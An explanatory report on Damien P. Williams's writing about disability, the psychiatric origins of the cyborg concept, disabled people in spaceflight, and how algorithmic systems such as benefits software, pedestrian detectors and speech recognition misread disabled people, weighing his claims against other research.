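# Damien P. Williams on disability, cyborgs and AI

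## Who is Damien P. Williams, and what ideas does he draw on?

Damien P. Williams is a philosopher of technology who writes about disability, cyborgs and artificial intelligence. He is an assistant professor of philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Much of his work on disability argues that the cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", was connected to disability and psychiatric medicine from the start, and that popular accounts have since written disabled people out of its history. He also argues that people build algorithmic systems (software that sorts, scores, predicts or generates by rules or learned patterns) on assumptions about normal bodies and minds, so these systems misread anyone who does not match those assumptions. In both cases, he wants disabled people's knowledge to direct what engineers make.

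Williams has a doctorate in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. His Virginia Tech dissertation, *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency* (2022), argues that the makers of AI build beliefs into it that they would never list as design choices, including religious and even magical ones. He compares the wish for obedient machine minds with old stories of magicians who put djinn and golems to work. One chapter covers racist, classist, ableist and gendered values in AI research. The next links eugenics, transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings through technology) and the "supercrip" story, in which a disabled person triumphs over the odds, to shared myths about whose lives count as fully human. That is a lot to connect in 58,000 words, and the argument about disability does not need the one about magic. But both rest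 on Williams's view that engineers dismiss what people learn from living in a particular body and social position, and so fail to foresee harms.

His teaching starts from the same view. In June 2025, Ashley Shew, Williams and Joshua Earle described in *Technology and Disability* a course that each of them teaches at a different university. Shew, a professor of science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, piloted it around 2015. The readings, which include memoir, poetry and novels, are mostly by disabled authors, because the main aim is for students to read disabled people as experts on their own lives. Williams has taught the course for three spring semesters to a mixture of philosophy, data science and public health students. He reports that some of them criticize technology in every other context but treat it as simply good when disability comes up. Earle teaches mostly engineers at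 the University of Virginia and tries to stop them from framing disability as a problem for design to solve, with what he calls "mixed results".

Shew also sat on Williams's dissertation committee, under the name Ashley S. Heflin, and much of what he reports about what disabled people want comes from her. In *Disability Concerns for Our Collective Futures* (2024), Shew in turn credits Williams with convincing her that nobody really knows what the word "intelligence" means. Because they have influenced each other, their agreement is not independent support for the views they share.

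### The medical and social models of disability

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair comes to a pharmacy counter that is chest-high to a standing person, and she cannot see the clerk or reach the card reader. On the medical model, disability is a defect in a person's body or mind, so the problem is her legs. The remedy is to treat them or compensate for them, for instance with a powered exoskeleton that lifts her to the height of the other customers. On the social model, people are disabled mainly by buildings, tools and expectations made for other kinds of bodies and minds, so the problem is the counter, and the remedy is to lower a section of it so that she can use it.

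The two models send money and effort to different places. Williams (2017) acted out the difference in *Technology, Disability, and Human Augmentation*, a guest lecture to a university seminar on disability. He sat down in front of the class and reached up and over, as a seated person must when most things happen at the height of a standing torso. Then he mimed lowering a tabletop, a change that takes carpentry rather than biomedical engineering. He complained that designers leave the table alone and try to raise the person, a point he took from Shew's paper "Up-Standing Norms".

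Two years later, in *Heavenly Bodies*, Williams (2019) put the social model in strong terms when he wrote that spaces and social assumptions disable people, not physical differences themselves. The counter fits this version well, since lowering it removes the whole difficulty. Pain is a harder case. In the questions after the 2017 lecture, an audience member described a mother whose back surgery left her with nerve damage, and who later received an implanted pain pump that became too dangerous to replace. A ramp would not have helped her back, and the medical treatments caused new problems. Williams's course covers "social, medical, and other models", which suggests that he does not think the first two fully explain disability.

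The choice of model also matters to people who build software. *Definition drives design* (2022) connects this choice with bias in AI systems that support decisions in areas such as healthcare.

The pharmacy counter illustrates a wider principle that Williams takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, that people build their values into the things they make. Winner's best-known example is Robert Moses, the New York planner whose parkway overpasses were too low for buses. This made it harder for people without cars, many of them Black or Puerto Rican, to get to the beach. Critics have replied that buses had other routes and that Moses probably did not intend the exclusion. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, reports both replies and answers that builders put values into things unconsciously as well as on purpose. His answer does not settle what Moses wanted, but it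 does apply to the pharmacy counter, which can shut out wheelchair users even if nobody dislikes them.

### Ableism, technoableism, bodymind and lived knowledge

Ableism means treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the standard and others as inferior. The term predates the work of the writers discussed here. In the 2017 lecture, Williams drew on the disability theorist Kim Sauder to explain it as the belief that one range of ability is right and every other range is an error.

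Technoableism is Shew's word for ableism in beliefs about technology. She defines it as the belief "that technology is the answer to disability", combined with a view of disability as a wrong way to be. The radio programme Science Friday credits the coinage to her 2023 book *Against Technoableism*, but Williams was already citing the word as hers in 2019. He used it with a slightly different emphasis, to describe how people praise a body with technology attached as "superior" while also marking it as other.

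Shew uses automatic captions and welcomes better software for managing insulin, but she argues that enthusiasm for technological fixes hides what happens afterwards. One of her examples is the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a form of artificial vision. Its maker discontinued it in 2019 without warning them. More than 350 people were left with unsupported implants, and a single broken wire could permanently end their artificial vision.

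Williams takes the term "bodymind", which treats body and mind as one thing, from the disability scholar Margaret Price. The term suits his history of the cyborg, which includes psychiatric drugs as well as artificial limbs and would be harder to tell with separate terms for body and mind.

Williams uses the phrase "lived experiential knowledge" for what people know from living in a particular body and social position, and he counts it as expertise. In his dissertation, he builds the idea from several feminist theories of knowledge. Standpoint theory holds that social position affects what a person is able to know, phenomenology studies experience from the inside, and intersectionality looks at how race, gender, disability and other positions combine. The woman at the pharmacy knows things about the counter that its designer does not, but that doesn't necessarily mean she knows the best way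 to rebuild it.

### From human augmentation to disability

In 2013, before he took up these ideas, Williams was writing about machine minds and personal identity. His conference paper "The Metaphysical Cyborg" dealt with the cultural and bodily changes people would have to go through before they could accept machine intelligences in daily life. *The Upgrading of Hermes Conrad*, published that year in the collection *Futurama and Philosophy* under the title "Go Upgrade Yourself", is a comic essay about a cartoon bureaucrat who replaces his body with machinery piece by piece until only his brain is left, and then wants to replace that too.

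Williams compares the story to the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after sailors have replaced every plank. A functionalist, who thinks a thing is what it does, will say that a mechanical heart pumping Hermes's blood is Hermes's heart. Some physicalists hold that the original parts matter, but they must then explain why people with pacemakers stay themselves. Williams blends these views and concludes that whether the self has changed depends on the manner, speed and number of the changes combined.

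The essay uses disability only as an example to test a theory of the self. Aimee Mullins, a runner and model with prosthetic legs, can change her height and speed by changing her legs. Williams wonders why people accept this but object to athletes using steroids, and guesses that they think she has already earned it through hardship. The essay does not discuss what disabled people want from technology.

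By March 2017 it had become the main question. The lecture begins with normalization, a term Williams takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. People adapt to a new technology and soon expect it. They go from thinking it normal to thinking it good, and then to thinking its absence bad. His example is the phone. Twenty years earlier hardly anyone needed one to get a job, but by 2017 a person without one missed opportunities.

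Williams then applies the same argument about normalization to bodies. The transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan had argued that society should repair disabilities rather than sidewalks, with exoskeletons in place of ramps, which he dismissed as "bandage culture". Williams objects that this assumes a baseline of correct human functioning, and that nobody has asked wheelchair users whether they want to walk. This objection is stronger than the one about normalization, which does not by itself favour exoskeletons, since a society can equally come to expect ramps and find fault with buildings that lack them. The problem is the assumption of a baseline body, and Williams needs a separate argument against it.

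His argument relies on reports from Shew, who told him that many wheelchair users do not want exoskeletons. They do not want all-terrain wheelchairs either, because health insurers class those as vehicles and will not pay for them. One of Shew's engineering students, who had gone into exoskeleton design because of his brother, left class in distress to phone him. The brother was glad he had found work he liked but said he did not need an exoskeleton. Williams adds that people adapt to a new disability in about eighteen months, so a new device can mean another long period of learning. He gave no source for that figure in the lecture, and one brother cannot speak for wheelchair users in general. Williams grants that some of them do want other technologies. His modest point that designers should find out what users want before they build is still hard to dispute.

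The lecture's historical claims are less well supported. Williams traces ableism and scientific racism to John Locke's distinction between primary qualities, which belong to an object itself, and secondary qualities such as colour. He says Locke extended the distinction to races of people, but quotes no passage where Locke does so. He also lists shape as a secondary quality, though Locke classed it as primary. The case against a baseline body does not depend on this history.

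Williams draws on Natalie Kane's essay "'Means Well' Technology", which is about well-meant designs that ignore how people will live with them. He mentions a pacemaker that a doctor can check over a wireless network, but that a stranger can attack if the maker forgot to secure it. That would be a security failure whatever the designer believed about disability. The exoskeleton fits his purpose better, because the designer's good intentions and idea of a normal body both lead to the same mistake.

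Towards the end, Williams returns to the puzzles of 2013. He had used them to ask when a person stops being the same person, and now he uses them to ask who gets to decide. He says that a wheelchair is an extension of the person who uses it, and that replacing it without asking is like cutting off someone's arm because a stronger one is available. In *Heavenly Bodies* he leaves out the identity puzzles because, he says, he has treated them elsewhere.

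### The main texts

Six of Damien P. Williams's texts matter most for this report. Rua M. Williams, the subject of the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, is a different scholar. Rua Williams's book *Disabling Intelligences* has a title confusingly similar to that of one of the six texts.

- **2017:** *Technology, Disability, and Human Augmentation*, a guest lecture with a transcript on his blog.
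- **2019:** *Heavenly Bodies*, a working paper on the cyborg's roots in disability and psychiatry.
- **2020:** "Master and Servant", a blog post on technology as a means of control and of resistance, which he adapted from a doctoral examination answer.
- **2021:** *Why AI Research Needs Disabled and Marginalized Perspectives*, a conference talk in which "AI" mostly means algorithmic systems and machine learning.
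- **2024:** *Disabling AI*, a published chapter on the values in such systems, in the *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **2026:** *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, a published chapter that applies Winner's ideas to AI.

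## Why does Williams say cyborgs have always been about disability?

At "Decolonizing Mars", an event at the Library of Congress in June 2018, several people suggested that disabled people might be better suited to life in space than everyone else. Some already get around by pushing off surfaces, and many are used to having technology joined to their bodies. Williams opens *Heavenly Bodies* with this conversation and builds a history of the cyborg around it. In his account, two researchers at a psychiatric hospital came up with the cyborg so that people could survive in space, where every human body is disabled. Popular culture then replaced this idea with a perfected superhuman and left disabled people out.

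### Psychiatry and the first cyborg

Manfred Clynes, an engineer and musician interested in feedback, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist known for his work on antidepressants, worked at Rockland State Hospital in Orangeburg, New York. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word "cyborg" for a person with added parts that extend the body's automatic controls so that it can live in a new environment. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish carrying a little water onto land, and said that a sufficiently clever fish would instead build a device that let it breathe air.

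Their main device was a small capsule that sits under the skin and slowly releases a drug for up to 200 days. Researchers had already implanted such capsules in rats. Clynes and Kline wanted to add a sensor. To control blood pressure, for example, the sensor would measure it, the system would compare the reading with the right value for conditions in space, and the difference would set the dose. It was essential that the astronaut never have to think about it, because someone who must keep checking equipment to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine".

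Williams traces the model to Kline's psychiatry. Kline gave depressed patients chemicals to regulate what their brains did not, and the cyborg would extend this to the whole body. There is good evidence for a connection. Alison Kafer, a scholar of feminism and disability and Williams's main guide to Rockland, reports in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013) that Kline had earlier tried the drug reserpine on people with schizophrenia. Clynes and Kline included it in the astronaut's emergency kit. According to Clynes, the paper began as an invitation to Kline to write about psychiatric drugs. But psychosis is only one of seventeen problems they discuss under separate headings, and some of their other proposals, such as a fuel cell to replace breathing, owe more to engineering.

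Williams also believes that many people do everything they can to conceal the cyborg's link with disability, but the history seems to have been forgotten rather than concealed. He finds it odd that Kline's *New York Times* obituary and two institutional biographies leave out the cyborg. Those omissions suggest that people writing about psychiatry had little interest in cyborgs, not that cyborg enthusiasts hid the psychiatry. The connection was public in 1960, when a *Life* magazine article introduced Kline as a famous psychiatrist and "researcher in mental drugs" at Rockland, as quoted in Afflictor's blog post *To Keep From Getting Numbed Their Brains Will Be Warmed Or Fed*.

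### Is everyone disabled in space?

Williams moves from psychiatry to disability through Ashley Shew's remark that we would all be disabled in space. Williams says that Clynes and Kline understood this too, and that people in space are therefore disabled under the social model of disability.

The fish example partly supports Williams, because the fish's difficulty comes from the mismatch between its body and dry land, not from a defect in the fish. But Clynes and Kline never call astronauts disabled or mention disabled people. They also favour "adapting man to his environment, rather than vice versa", which is the reverse of what the social model recommends. In the pharmacy example, their approach would mean using the exoskeleton. Williams's point works better for spacecraft than for the vacuum of space, because people design spacecraft, whose hatches, seats and emergency drills suit some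 bodies more than others.

He also compares astronauts with diabetics and with people who have peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that can dull feeling in the hands and feet. People with these conditions have to watch their bodies closely to stay safe, and he thinks space travellers will need the same skill. This may well be true of real astronauts, but Clynes and Kline invented the cyborg to spare astronauts that kind of vigilance. An implant that measured blood sugar and released insulin by itself would be close to their design, because it would automate the checking that a diabetic otherwise has to do.

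### Rockland's patients

Kafer writes that the Rockland hospital was badly overcrowded in the 1940s and 1950s, and that many patients lived there indefinitely and under heavy medication. Kline founded a research centre there in 1952, and Kafer thinks some of the patients were probably subjects in his drug trials. She quotes Kline's description of the first weeks on reserpine, when patients felt they had lost control of their impulses, and some screamed and threw themselves to the floor. Kline apparently thought they improved later.

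Kafer connects this with a passage in the 1960 paper. Clynes and Kline thought an astronaut might become psychotic on a long voyage and refuse medication, so they wanted a crewmate or someone on Earth to be able to trigger the drugs remotely. The passage shows that they found it acceptable to medicate a person who refused, but it is not evidence of what happened to any particular patient.

Williams writes that Clynes and Kline's work on antidepressants "very likely" depended on testing and treating patients against their will. This goes a little further than his source, Kafer, who questions the ethics of the trials but cites no records about consent. Her evidence concerns a schizophrenia drug, and she describes Clynes's job as instruments and data processing. The inference is still reasonable for Kline, because people who cannot leave a hospital cannot easily refuse its doctors. Williams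 adds, citing Harriet Washington's *Medical Apartheid* among others, that American researchers widely tested institutionalized patients without consent well into the 1970s.

Williams is less careful about abuse at Rockland. He dates accusations of physical abuse, malnourishment and rape there to the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, and says that these things did happen on Kline and Clynes's watch. But the news reports Kafer cites for rape and deaths from tranquilizers date from 1978 to 1988. She also says that state investigations consistently rejected the charges, although the number of charges gives her pause. Kline was still at Rockland when the earlier reports appeared, but he ran a research centre there, not the whole hospital.

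Williams makes his boldest claim in his conclusion, where he calls the cyborg a category "invented specifically to address the lived experiences of marginalized and oppressed people". The 1960 paper does not support this, because Clynes and Kline were designing for astronauts. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the history Williams himself gives. If Rockland's patients were research material, the cyborg's development harmed them and was not meant to help them.

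Other scholars have taken up the milder version of the claim in Williams's title. Earle (2026), in *Cyborg Maintenance*, cites him for the view that cyborgs have always been about disability, imagination and maintenance. Earle's reasons are that Clynes and Kline thought long space journeys would require augmented bodies, and that Kline was a founder of modern antidepressant treatment. These facts link the cyborg to psychiatry, and so to disability if depression and schizophrenia count as disabilities, as Earle and Williams both accept. They do not show that the cyborg was about disability.

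### How the superhuman took over

Williams argues that as the Space Race went on, the public story came to be about exceptional men with "the right stuff". People stopped asking how human bodies would have to change, and the cyborg later returned as a superhuman. He insists that the concept "was never about a perfectible ideal" and was always about survival. But the ambition to improve on humanity was there from the start, alongside the concern with survival. Clynes and Kline open by inviting man to take an active part in his own evolution, and they close by promising a larger dimension for his spirit.

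Williams's claim has better support in recent popular culture. In *The Problem of the Sexy Cyborg*, Earle (2024) looks at films, comics and video games and finds that their cyborgs are nearly always white, slim or muscular, and stronger than anyone alive. The most common cause of real amputations is poor circulation from diabetes, which is more frequent among poor people. Earle picked his own examples and grants that the *Matrix* films are a huge exception, so his work illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

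Williams takes the word "tryborg" from the poet Jillian Weise, who has a prosthetic leg and uses it for non-disabled people who call themselves cyborgs because they use or admire technology. His example is Amber Case, who gave a 2010 TED talk titled "We are all cyborgs now". Weise complains that tryborgs want the glamour without the upkeep. An implant or prosthesis needs repairs and daily adjustment, and it can cause a dangerous infection. The glamorous version also leaves out the cost. Kafer mentions a celebrated "cyborg-style" hand that sold for $18,000, not including training or maintenance.

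Shew gives an example of how the ideal distorts what people see. An amputee friend of hers used a wheelchair on some days and crutches on others, depending on her plans. When she switched from the chair to crutches, people assumed she was recovering, but she had been an amputee for eighteen years and was not going to recover any further.

Williams uses the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson's *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* to show that the problem extends beyond America. Robertson's term "cyborg-ableism" means much the same as Williams's use of "technoableism". She describes how Japan removed disabled veterans from the streets for the 1964 Olympics. Until recently, many disabled athletes could not train with able-bodied teammates and had to raise the money for their own prostheses. Those who succeeded risked being accused of exploiting their disability, even as government and industry were developing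 robotic limbs. Robertson links this treatment to *gotai*, a traditional idea that a whole body has five parts, such as a head, two arms and two legs. Exoskeletons fit this idea because they strengthen limbs that a person already has. They do nothing for someone like the writer Hirotada Ototake, who was born without fully developed arms or legs. Robertson does not go back to Clynes and Kline, so her book helps Williams with the cyborg's later history but not its origin.

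Williams blames transhumanists for some of this. He accuses two of them, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, of ableist notions of the "perfect" body, but he does so in a single sentence and does not quote them. Earle and Shew (2024) give better examples in *Cyborg-Technology Relations*. They cite Hugh Herr, who builds computerized prosthetic legs and says he sees broken technology where others see disability. They also cite Ray Kurzweil and Martine Rothblatt, who hope people will copy their minds into computers and so escape disability altogether.

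Transhumanists could answer that they have no single perfect body in mind. By Earle's own description, many of them want people to be free to choose whatever body suits their purposes. Wanting stronger legs for yourself does not insult people who use wheelchairs. But Williams's criticism applies when transhumanists treat other people's bodies as errors, or propose to take away what those people rely on, as Zoltan Istvan did with sidewalks.

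### Who counts as a cyborg?

Williams never settles on one definition of a cyborg. He begins with people whose biotechnology lets them regulate their own internal processes, which is close to what Clynes and Kline meant. Later he says that most if not all disabled people are cyborgs. He then asks whether trans people might be cyborgs too, since many use hormone therapy or binders (garments that flatten the chest) and have to pass through airport scanners. In that respect he thinks they resemble a person with an ostomy bag, a pouch that collects bodily waste, more than a diabetic with an insulin pump. By his conclusion, he has added Black people, women and queer people to those who should lead the way in explaining what a cyborg is, because they are used to adapting to hostile surroundings.

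Hormone therapy fits Williams's opening definition. A binder fits only if clothing counts as technology, and being Black or a woman does not fit. His test for being a cyborg has changed from depending on technology to experiencing hostility. That experience may be a good reason to listen to someone, but it need not involve any relation between a body and a machine. On the later test, a woman with no device could have a better claim to be a cyborg than a rich man with a pacemaker.

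The philosopher Andy Clark, at the other extreme, thinks that humans have always been cyborgs because they have always relied on tools. Earle and Shew have some sympathy for this view but define a cyborg more narrowly, as a bodymind that contains, or fundamentally relies on, technology without which "significant embodied life functions would not be possible". They include wheelchairs, hearing aids and medication for depression, and acknowledge that they are going beyond Clynes and Kline. They also hold that a person remains a cyborg when the device is off. Weise, for instance, writes of being afraid at night after removing the prosthetic leg, because it would be hard to run from an intruder or fight back.

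This definition does not easily exclude Clark's view, because people without clothes or shelter in a cold winter would also soon lose some significant life functions. Earle answers that this is a different kind of dependence, since most people do not fear for their safety when they take off their glasses, though very short-sighted people who live alone might. He adds that the pressures of ableism help to make someone a cyborg. This does exclude people who only depend on warm clothes. But it also seems to mean that a person with a pacemaker would not be a cyborg in a society without ableism, which is a strange result for a definition that began with technology.

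In her "Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, uses the cyborg as a metaphor for anything that crosses the line between human and machine or human and animal, and says that we are all cyborgs. She suggests that "severely handicapped people" may have the most intense experiences of such mixing. Kafer objects that Haraway's only example of such a person is fictional, a girl in a science-fiction novel whose brain lives on inside a spaceship, and that disabled people no longer appear once the manifesto turns to politics. Other feminists had criticized Haraway for calling Asian factory workers cyborgs, but none of those Kafer discusses objected to her calling disabled people cyborgs.

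Williams adopts this criticism but not Kafer's own proposal, which is to call disabled people cyborgs for their political practices and not for their bodies. One of her examples is Laura Hershey, who appeared on charity posters as a child and later led protests against the same charity's telethon. Hershey needed a power wheelchair and a ventilator, so she depended on the medical industry that she was criticizing. Kafer considers her a cyborg because of how she handled this contradiction. Kafer warns that if using a device is enough to make someone a cyborg, the word only marks disabled people as a separate kind of human being. Williams makes the equation that Kafer rejects when he says that most disabled people are cyborgs.

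In *Cyborg Realities / Cyborg Imaginaries / Cyborg Revolutions*, Rua M. Williams quotes Weise's objection to Haraway's metaphor: "Our lives are not metaphors." Damien Williams is more accommodating. He thinks people can and should keep using Haraway's cyborg, provided they honour the concept's original meaning as well as its later development. But the original meaning was about astronauts. Kafer makes a more exact request, that people acknowledge that part of the cyborg's history took place in an institution that confined people. Anyone who uses the metaphor could acknowledge this without accepting that Clynes and Kline invented the cyborg for marginalized people.

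### Are disabled people better prepared for space?

The suggestion from the Mars event has some history behind it. In a 2021 talk, Williams described the Gallaudet Eleven, deaf and hard-of-hearing men from a Washington, DC, school for deaf students that is now Gallaudet University. NASA studied them to learn about weightlessness and disorientation, because their inner ears worked differently from most people's. The inner ear governs balance as well as hearing, and Clynes and Kline had considered draining the fluid from astronauts' inner ears to prevent disorientation. NASA was therefore studying men who already had something like the change Clynes and Kline had considered making artificially.

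This is the best case for the view that a disability can be an advantage in space, but it is narrow, because the advantage depends on the balance organs and many deaf people have ordinary balance. Williams's main complaint is that NASA then used what it learned from deaf people to train astronauts, yet as of 2021 no deaf person had been an astronaut.

Shew claims more broadly that people who move by pushing off surfaces or pulling with their arms would do better in weightlessness and could teach others. This is plausible, but recent flights have hardly tested it. Michaela Benthaus, a German engineer with a spinal cord injury, became the first wheelchair user in space when she flew with the company Blue Origin on 20 December 2025. Dunn (2025), in *Paraplegic engineer becomes the first wheelchair user to blast into space*, reports that the flight took about ten minutes, with a little over three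 of weightlessness. The launch tower already had a lift, and Blue Origin added a board so that she could slide between the hatch and her seat. After landing, two people carried her out of the capsule and down a few steps, and the recovery team rolled out a carpet on the desert floor so that she could reach her wheelchair.

The social model describes this flight well, because a few cheap changes to the surroundings were enough. But Benthaus was a passenger in a capsule that flies itself, and three minutes of weightlessness is too short to show whether wheelchair users adapt to it faster than other people. Blue Origin had earlier flown tourists with limited mobility, sight or hearing.

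John McFall, a British surgeon and former Paralympic sprinter who lost a leg at nineteen, has gone through a much longer process. The European Space Agency (ESA) chose him in 2022 for a study of whether someone with a prosthetic leg could live on the International Space Station. The study found that a six-month stay was technically feasible, according to the British government's announcement, *First astronaut with a disability cleared for space station mission*. ESA cleared him medically in February 2025.

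McFall described the method in *One giant leap*, an interview with the British doctors' magazine The Doctor. Nobody had designed the station, the spacecraft or the emergency procedures for disabled people, so the question was whether he could meet the existing requirements. The study also had to avoid significant extra costs. The person had to fit the equipment, which is far from what Williams wants. ESA calls McFall the expert on the project, but he told SpaceDaily that his part in the clearance was "relatively passive".

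McFall sounds a good deal like Shew on weightlessness. *Esittelyssä parastronautti John McFall* (Mäkinen, August 2024), a Finnish interview, quotes him as saying that everyone is a little mobility-impaired in space. In *'Is having two legs useful' in space?* (Baker, 2026), he wonders whether a second leg is much use in orbit. He has not yet been to space. In July 2026 the British government signed an agreement with Vast, an American company building a private space station. *Agreement moves Paralympian McFall closer to historic space mission* (Attwood, 2026) describes the agreement as a step towards his flight. As of October, he was expected to go in 2027, according to *Ex-atleta paralímpico pode se tornar o primeiro astronauta com deficiência a ir* (Sznajderman, 2026).

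## How does Williams say algorithmic systems misread disabled people?

Disabled people often have to adapt to software that engineers designed for someone else, like McFall with the space station. In *Disabling AI* (2024), Williams explains how assumptions about what a normal life is get into such software, and gives examples of people it misreads. His own evidence is often limited, but researchers have since confirmed parts of the argument, most clearly for speech recognition and hiring.

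### How assumptions become data

Suppose officials at a benefits agency believe disabled people are better off in institutions than at home. They approve residential care more readily than home care, and their decisions go into the agency's records. A company trains software on those records, and the software learns to recommend residential care. When officials follow its recommendations, they create new records that a company can use to train the next version.

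This invented case follows the process that Williams describes. He stresses that the software has found a real pattern in past decisions rather than malfunctioned, and that the prejudice came from the people who made those decisions. His fullest example is about policing. Officers arrest Black people disproportionately, so mugshot databases contain too many Black faces, and companies then train facial recognition systems on those databases. He doesn't trace the whole process in any of his disability examples.

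Williams uses "bias" to mean any tendency or expectation towards a particular point of view, not prejudice, so anyone who learns to anticipate patterns has biases. These biases do harm when they serve an unexamined prejudice. To prevent this, he recommends "bracketing", a practice from qualitative research in which people identify their own expectations and work out where those are likely to lead. For example, the designer of a fall detector might notice that she expects people to walk with even steps, and ask which people walk differently.

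The distinction is useful because a fall detector, like the pharmacy counter, can fail people even when its designer has nothing against them. Williams allows for this when he says that harm can come from being unable to bracket expectations as well as from being unwilling to. Designers can bracket only the expectations they notice, which is one reason he wants other people involved.

*Definition drives design* shows how early these expectations can enter a project. Before anyone writes an algorithm, a team must decide what the system is for, which data it will use, what it should measure and how people will use its results. Each choice depends on what the team thinks disability is. Software for reviewing benefits claims would look for diagnoses under the medical model, and for evidence of what people can and cannot do in their surroundings under the social model. Under Kafer's relational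 model, which treats disability as experienced through relationships and politics, it would look for gaps in a person's support.

These definitions cover different people. A hypothetical applicant with severe arthritis may struggle in most buildings but lack a qualifying diagnosis. Another with chronic pain may have a qualifying diagnosis but few difficulties, thanks to good treatment and support. Two teams using different definitions could therefore each build accurate software and still turn down different applicants.

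### Benefits decisions

Agencies across the United States use software, including assessment questionnaires and electronic checks on home-care visits, when deciding what help disabled people receive. Williams thinks these systems carry over old beliefs about how disabled people should live, some from the nineteenth century, when institutions were the usual response to disability. People whose lives do not match those beliefs may get too little help, or the wrong kind.

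Williams's best source is a 2020 report by Lydia X. Z. Brown and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, because it deals directly with disability benefits. He also cites a 2019 study of racial bias by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They found that a healthcare algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending to estimate need. The same method could hurt disabled people who have had trouble getting to a clinic, since their past spending would also be low, but the researchers did not test this.

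Williams adds that many recipients cannot marry or live with a partner for fear of losing their benefits. This serious harm comes from the eligibility rules, so software that applied them perfectly would have the same effect.

He also asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to help with benefits decisions, and it consistently offered more money for care in a facility than for care at home. He does not report how many times he asked. Care in a facility often costs more, so the larger sums don't necessarily show a bias towards it. In 2026 he wrote that generative systems now guiding people through benefits claims repeat the old ableist biases, but he gave no source for this.

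### Self-driving cars and the trouble with averages

Williams says that the vision systems of automated vehicles have failed to classify wheelchair users and people on crutches as pedestrians. In his 2021 talk, he said that the car may then not protect them as it would someone walking upright. A car may still brake for an object it cannot classify, but it will be worse at predicting where that object will go. His source is a 2018 magazine article by the journalist Karen Hao, and he gives no error rates.

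*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a test of pedestrian detectors on street scenes, provides some indirect support. The detectors missed more people when something hid part of the body, such as a low obstacle in front of the legs, and when people stood with their legs together. This suggests that the detectors rely partly on the outline of a walking body, which a wheelchair user does not have. But the test did not directly compare detection of wheelchair users with detection of people walking.

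Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tested how well detection programs recognize people using mobility aids. They filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot, trained seven programs on part of the footage, and scored each program on whether it found each person, chose the right category and marked the right position. The program with the best overall precision scored 72 out of 100 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without aids and 9 for cane users. All seven often confused cane users with other pedestrians.

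So detectors can learn to recognize wheelchair users, and can even find them more reliably than people on foot. The test does not show that cars on the road do this, because the programs were trained and tested on the same parking lot and the same few wheelchairs. It did not include crutches, and the people in the footage were graduate students playing the part, who may not move the way regular users of mobility aids do.

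Liu and colleagues also point out that the best-known driving datasets, including Waymo's, put all pedestrians in a single category. A company that tests its software only on these datasets cannot tell how often the software misses wheelchair users.

A high overall score can hide poor performance on a small group. In an invented example, a detector encounters 9,900 people on foot and recognizes 99% of them, or 9,801. It also encounters 100 wheelchair users and recognizes 60. Its overall score is 98.6%, even though it missed 40% of the wheelchair users. If it had missed all of them, it would still have scored 98%. Recognizing every wheelchair user would raise the score by only 0.4 percentage points, and engineers could gain just as much by getting it to recognize 40 of the 99 people on foot it missed. If they care only about the average, they have little reason to improve how well it recognizes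 wheelchair users.

More pictures of wheelchair users would probably improve this detector if it was trained on few of them. The Montreal results suggest that cane users are a harder problem, because the programs had plenty of footage of them and still did badly. Liu and colleagues think the cane is too thin to detect easily.

A separate score for each group would reveal the failure in the invented example, but it would hide differences within the group. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analysed the answers of 135 people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters. They had looked at photographs of sidewalk obstacles and judged whether they could get past. At least 80% of the people using the same aid agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. A car or route planner that relied on the average wheelchair user's answer would leave some people on sidewalks they cannot use.

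### Monitoring how people walk and talk

Williams expects similar failures from wearable devices that monitor the body, some of which are meant to study how a person walks and warn of a coming fall. He says devices trained on non-disabled walkers will not accurately recognize the gait of someone with spina bifida or cerebral palsy. Such a person might get constant false alarms, or no warning before a real fall. This is a reasonable prediction, but he cites no test of it.

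Other devices are meant to monitor conversations and suggest a better tone of voice. Williams mainly worries that developers will treat their own way of talking as correct, and that the device will prompt Black users to calm down when they are speaking normally. He thinks these devices will serve disabled and neurodivergent Black people especially badly. He also says that speech recognition has historically had difficulty with speech affected by disability. He cites no study for this either, but in this case other researchers have found strong evidence.

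Much of this research concerns dysarthria, unclear speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles used for speaking. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that earlier studies often found word error rates (roughly, the share of words the software gets wrong) above 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe dysarthria. Newer software still has the problem. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports results on 11,218 recordings, with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR having an error rate of about 4% on the mildest cases and 74% on the most severe.

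Better training data can fix some of this. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) retrained the part of a recognition system that processes sound, and cut its average error rate on dysarthric speech from 71% to 32%. A system that gets about a third of the words wrong is still frustrating to use. They recommend training on speech from other dysarthric speakers as well as from the individual user. These studies test whether software recognizes words, not whether devices misjudge tone.

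### Robots, exams and text detectors

Williams objects to therapy in which researchers use robots to "correct" the behaviour of autistic children. The designers take non-autistic behaviour as the goal, so they treat a child's own way of communicating as a mistake, and the child learns to hide it. More data would not help, because the goal is the problem, and a more accurate robot would only be more efficient at teaching children to hide how they communicate.

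Williams says that researchers almost always do this work in ways that dehumanize autistic people, citing an article by Rua M. Williams in a philosophy journal. A philosophical argument can show what is wrong with the aim, but only a systematic review of the research could support "almost always".

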